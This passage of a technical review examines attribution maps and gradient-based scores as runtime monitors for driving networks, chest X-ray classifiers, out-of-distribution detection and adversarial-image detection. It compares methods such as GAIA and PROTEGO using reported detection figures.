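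*XMutant* (2025) uses attribution maps to generate difficult inputs for a network, with ThirdEye's score as the guide in simulated driving. It found that the best attribution method depended on the type of task and on whether the test involved the network alone or the whole driving system. ThirdEye's results with SmoothGrad may therefore not hold for Integrated Gradients.

Some newer driving monitors don't use attribution maps. *EvoEye* (2026) monitors Apollo, a complete driving system from Baidu, by reading the messages that its modules for perception, prediction, planning and control exchange. The paper compares this monitor with two rule-based safety indicators and an autoencoder that reads the same messages.

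### Do maps add anything to confidence?

The driving experiments could not compare attribution maps with a classifier's confidence, because a steering network outputs an angle and no softmax probability. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) makes this comparison for chest X-ray classifiers across three hospital sites, two network designs and three explanation methods.

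The study measures error detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen correct prediction. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. For a detector calibrated before deployment, the results rule out an AUROC gain of more than 0.011 from adding the maps to confidence. Even after recalibration at the new hospital, they rule out a gain of more than 0.024.

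This is stronger evidence than a finding of no significant benefit, because a small study could miss a large benefit. Earlier work within a single dataset found marginal gains from combining confidence with explanation quality, which is consistent with these limits. The result covers one type of image, so it does not show that maps are useless for monitoring other classifiers.

The same study also warns against using localisation as a sign of correctness. Overlap between the maps and the parts of the lung that radiologists had marked was not good evidence that a diagnosis was right, which is a problem for any monitor that trusts a diagnosis because of such overlap. The study also found a reversal that depended on the site, which researchers at a single hospital could not have noticed.

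### Unfamiliar images

Detecting out-of-distribution inputs differs from detecting errors because the monitor only has to identify images unlike the training data. Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with pictures of clothing suggested that a program could detect differences in the maps that people miss.

*GAIA* (2023) uses gradients to detect unfamiliar images, without drawing a heat map. It computes the derivatives of a class logit with respect to the feature maps inside a convolutional network rather than the pixels. Each layer has many feature maps, or channels, each a grid of numbers. Many of these derivatives are exactly zero for familiar images, but far fewer are zero for unfamiliar ones, especially in the deeper layers.

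The first version, GAIA-Z, turns this observation into a score:

1. For each channel, calculate the share of cells whose derivative is not zero.
2. Square these shares, add them up over all channels and layers, and take the square root.
3. Raise an alarm if the result exceeds the threshold.

Suppose a network has only two channels. A familiar image with non-zero shares of 0.2 and 0.1 would score √(0.04 + 0.01) = 0.22. An unfamiliar image with shares of 0.8 and 0.6 would score 1.

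The second version, GAIA-A, starts from the average derivative in each channel, which Grad-CAM uses as the channel's weight. Unfamiliar images tend to produce more extreme averages. GAIA-A also combines the outputs for all classes instead of using only the predicted class's output, and divides each channel's result by the square root of a similar average from the last layer.

According to the paper, a network cannot clearly attribute its prediction when it does not recognise the image, so it spreads importance over many irrelevant features. The accompanying proof shows only that a feature gets no importance if its derivative is always zero, not why unfamiliar images should produce fewer zero derivatives. A zero derivative at one image also does not mean that the feature contributed nothing, as the saturation examples show. The evidence for GAIA therefore comes from its experiments.

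#### GAIA's detection scores

The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that each method missed at a false-alarm rate of 5%, meaning that its threshold wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of very small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. BiT-S is a large convolutional network. Energy combines all the logits into one number, and ASH removes many of a late layer's activations before computing a score.

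| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | ImageNet, BiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 51% | 83% | 77% |
| Energy | 40% | 83% | 71% |
| ASH | 26% | 81% | 32% |
| GAIA-Z | 3% | 29% | 53% |
| GAIA-A | 13% | 69% | 37% |

Both versions of GAIA beat softmax confidence by a wide margin on average. GAIA-Z did best on the small photographs, and ASH did best on ImageNet. Users of GAIA have to choose a version and which layers to include, although according to the paper GAIA has no settings to tune, while ASH needs careful tuning. The ImageNet results use only the network's last block of layers. With all blocks, GAIA-Z would have missed 63% instead of 53%, and GAIA-A 42% instead of 37%.

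GAIA-Z's advantage also varied widely with the type of unfamiliar image. It missed 11% of texture images, while softmax confidence missed 83%. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, GAIA-Z missed 65% and softmax confidence missed 64%. An operator who does not know what kind of unfamiliar image will arrive cannot count on the average gain.

GAIA-A's gain came mostly from the steps it adds to ordinary attribution. In another of the paper's tests, the researchers used gradients of the predicted class only, as most attribution maps do, and GAIA-A missed 71% of the unfamiliar images on ImageNet, the same as the energy score. Combining all classes and dividing by the last layer's average reduced this to 37%.

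GAIA also does worse on vision transformers, which the paper attributes to the way they encode position and to a lack of attribution methods for them. The activation functions are probably also a cause, at least for GAIA-Z, which counts exact zeros. ReLU networks produce many zeros because an inactive ReLU unit passes back no gradient, but the smooth activation functions in transformers rarely have a derivative of exactly zero. The paper suggests using uncertainty in the attention matrices instead, but leaves this for future work.

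### Adversarial images

An adversarial image contains small changes designed to make a network give the wrong label. Mohseni and colleagues describe two earlier detectors that used saliency maps. In 2017, Fong and Vedaldi trained a network to separate clean from adversarial images, with high accuracy against a simple attack. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on images combined with their saliency maps. Mohseni and colleagues also note that later evaluations of defences found limitations against more complex attacks.

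*PROTEGO* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detector for vision transformers that classifies images as normal or adversarial. It feeds the encoder's output features into a single linear layer trained on clean images and attacked versions of them. The paper discusses attention rollout and gradient-weighted rollout at length, but the detector uses neither.

The rollout maps are only illustrations. In one example, gradient-weighted rollout highlights an eagle's head and beak in the clean image, but mainly the edges of the image after an attack. This suggests a monitor could use such maps, but a few examples cannot establish a detection rate.

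The table gives the range of AUC scores (the same measure as AUROC) for distinguishing attacked images from clean ones, over six types of attack. The results include only one comparison method, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which measures how an image's features are spread relative to those of its nearest neighbours.

| Network | LID | PROTEGO |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.65–0.90 | 0.98–1.00 |
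| ViT-B/32 | 0.62–0.89 | 0.92–1.00 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 0.68–0.89 | 0.95–1.00 |

PROTEGO clearly beat LID, although the paper's claim that every score exceeds 0.95 is wrong for two attacks on ViT-B/32. The paper doesn't compare PROTEGO with softmax confidence, the simplest signal, so the results don't show whether the features add anything to it.

The scores may also overstate how well PROTEGO would work in use. The paper describes a step that subtracts the clean image's features from those of its attacked version, but a deployed monitor never has the clean version. The description does not make clear whether the tests also relied on this step. If they did, the scores would not apply to real use. Wu, Pan and colleagues claim that the detector works against attacks it has not seen, but their results do not separate familiar attacks from new ones. They acknowledge that it does not transfer well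 between models.

A monitor with an AUC close to 1 can still miss many attacks when false alarms must be rare. Suppose the scores of clean and attacked images follow normal distributions with equal variance, and the AUC is 0.98. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor would catch about 72% of the attacks. If attacks were so rare that the false-alarm rate had to be 0.01%, the monitor would catch only about 21%.

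An attacker can also alter a map without changing the model's prediction, so a normal-looking map doesn't guarantee that the image is clean. Attackers can tamper with the model too, and in Casper and colleagues' trojan benchmark, most maps were little better than an edge detector at locating the trigger.

### The missing comparison

No published monitor, even from 2025 or 2026, appears to test SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and attention maps on the same failures. ThirdEye uses only SmoothGrad, GAIA uses internal gradients, and PROTEGO uses features. Other results give little idea of how the three explanation methods would rank. SmoothGrad's steadier maps might cause fewer false alarms than Integrated Gradients, and attention rollout's nearly uniform maps might hardly react to a failure. However, stability scores alone can't show whether a map changes when the model fails.

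*PhaseWin* (2026) comes close to testing attribution maps as failure detectors. It compares attribution methods, including the plain gradient and an integral of gradients, on ImageNet photographs that a network had misclassified, to find which regions support the wrong label. For one network, these two methods had almost identical insertion scores, 0.189 and 0.193. The experiment can help someone diagnose a known mistake, but it can't measure false alarms because it includes no correct predictions.

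The monitors described above also come from research experiments on stored images or in simulators. None of these studies documents an AI developer using pixel attribution to monitor a product in service, though developers may do this without publishing it. There are therefore no published field results on how many real failures such a monitor catches or how many false alarms its operators have to handle.
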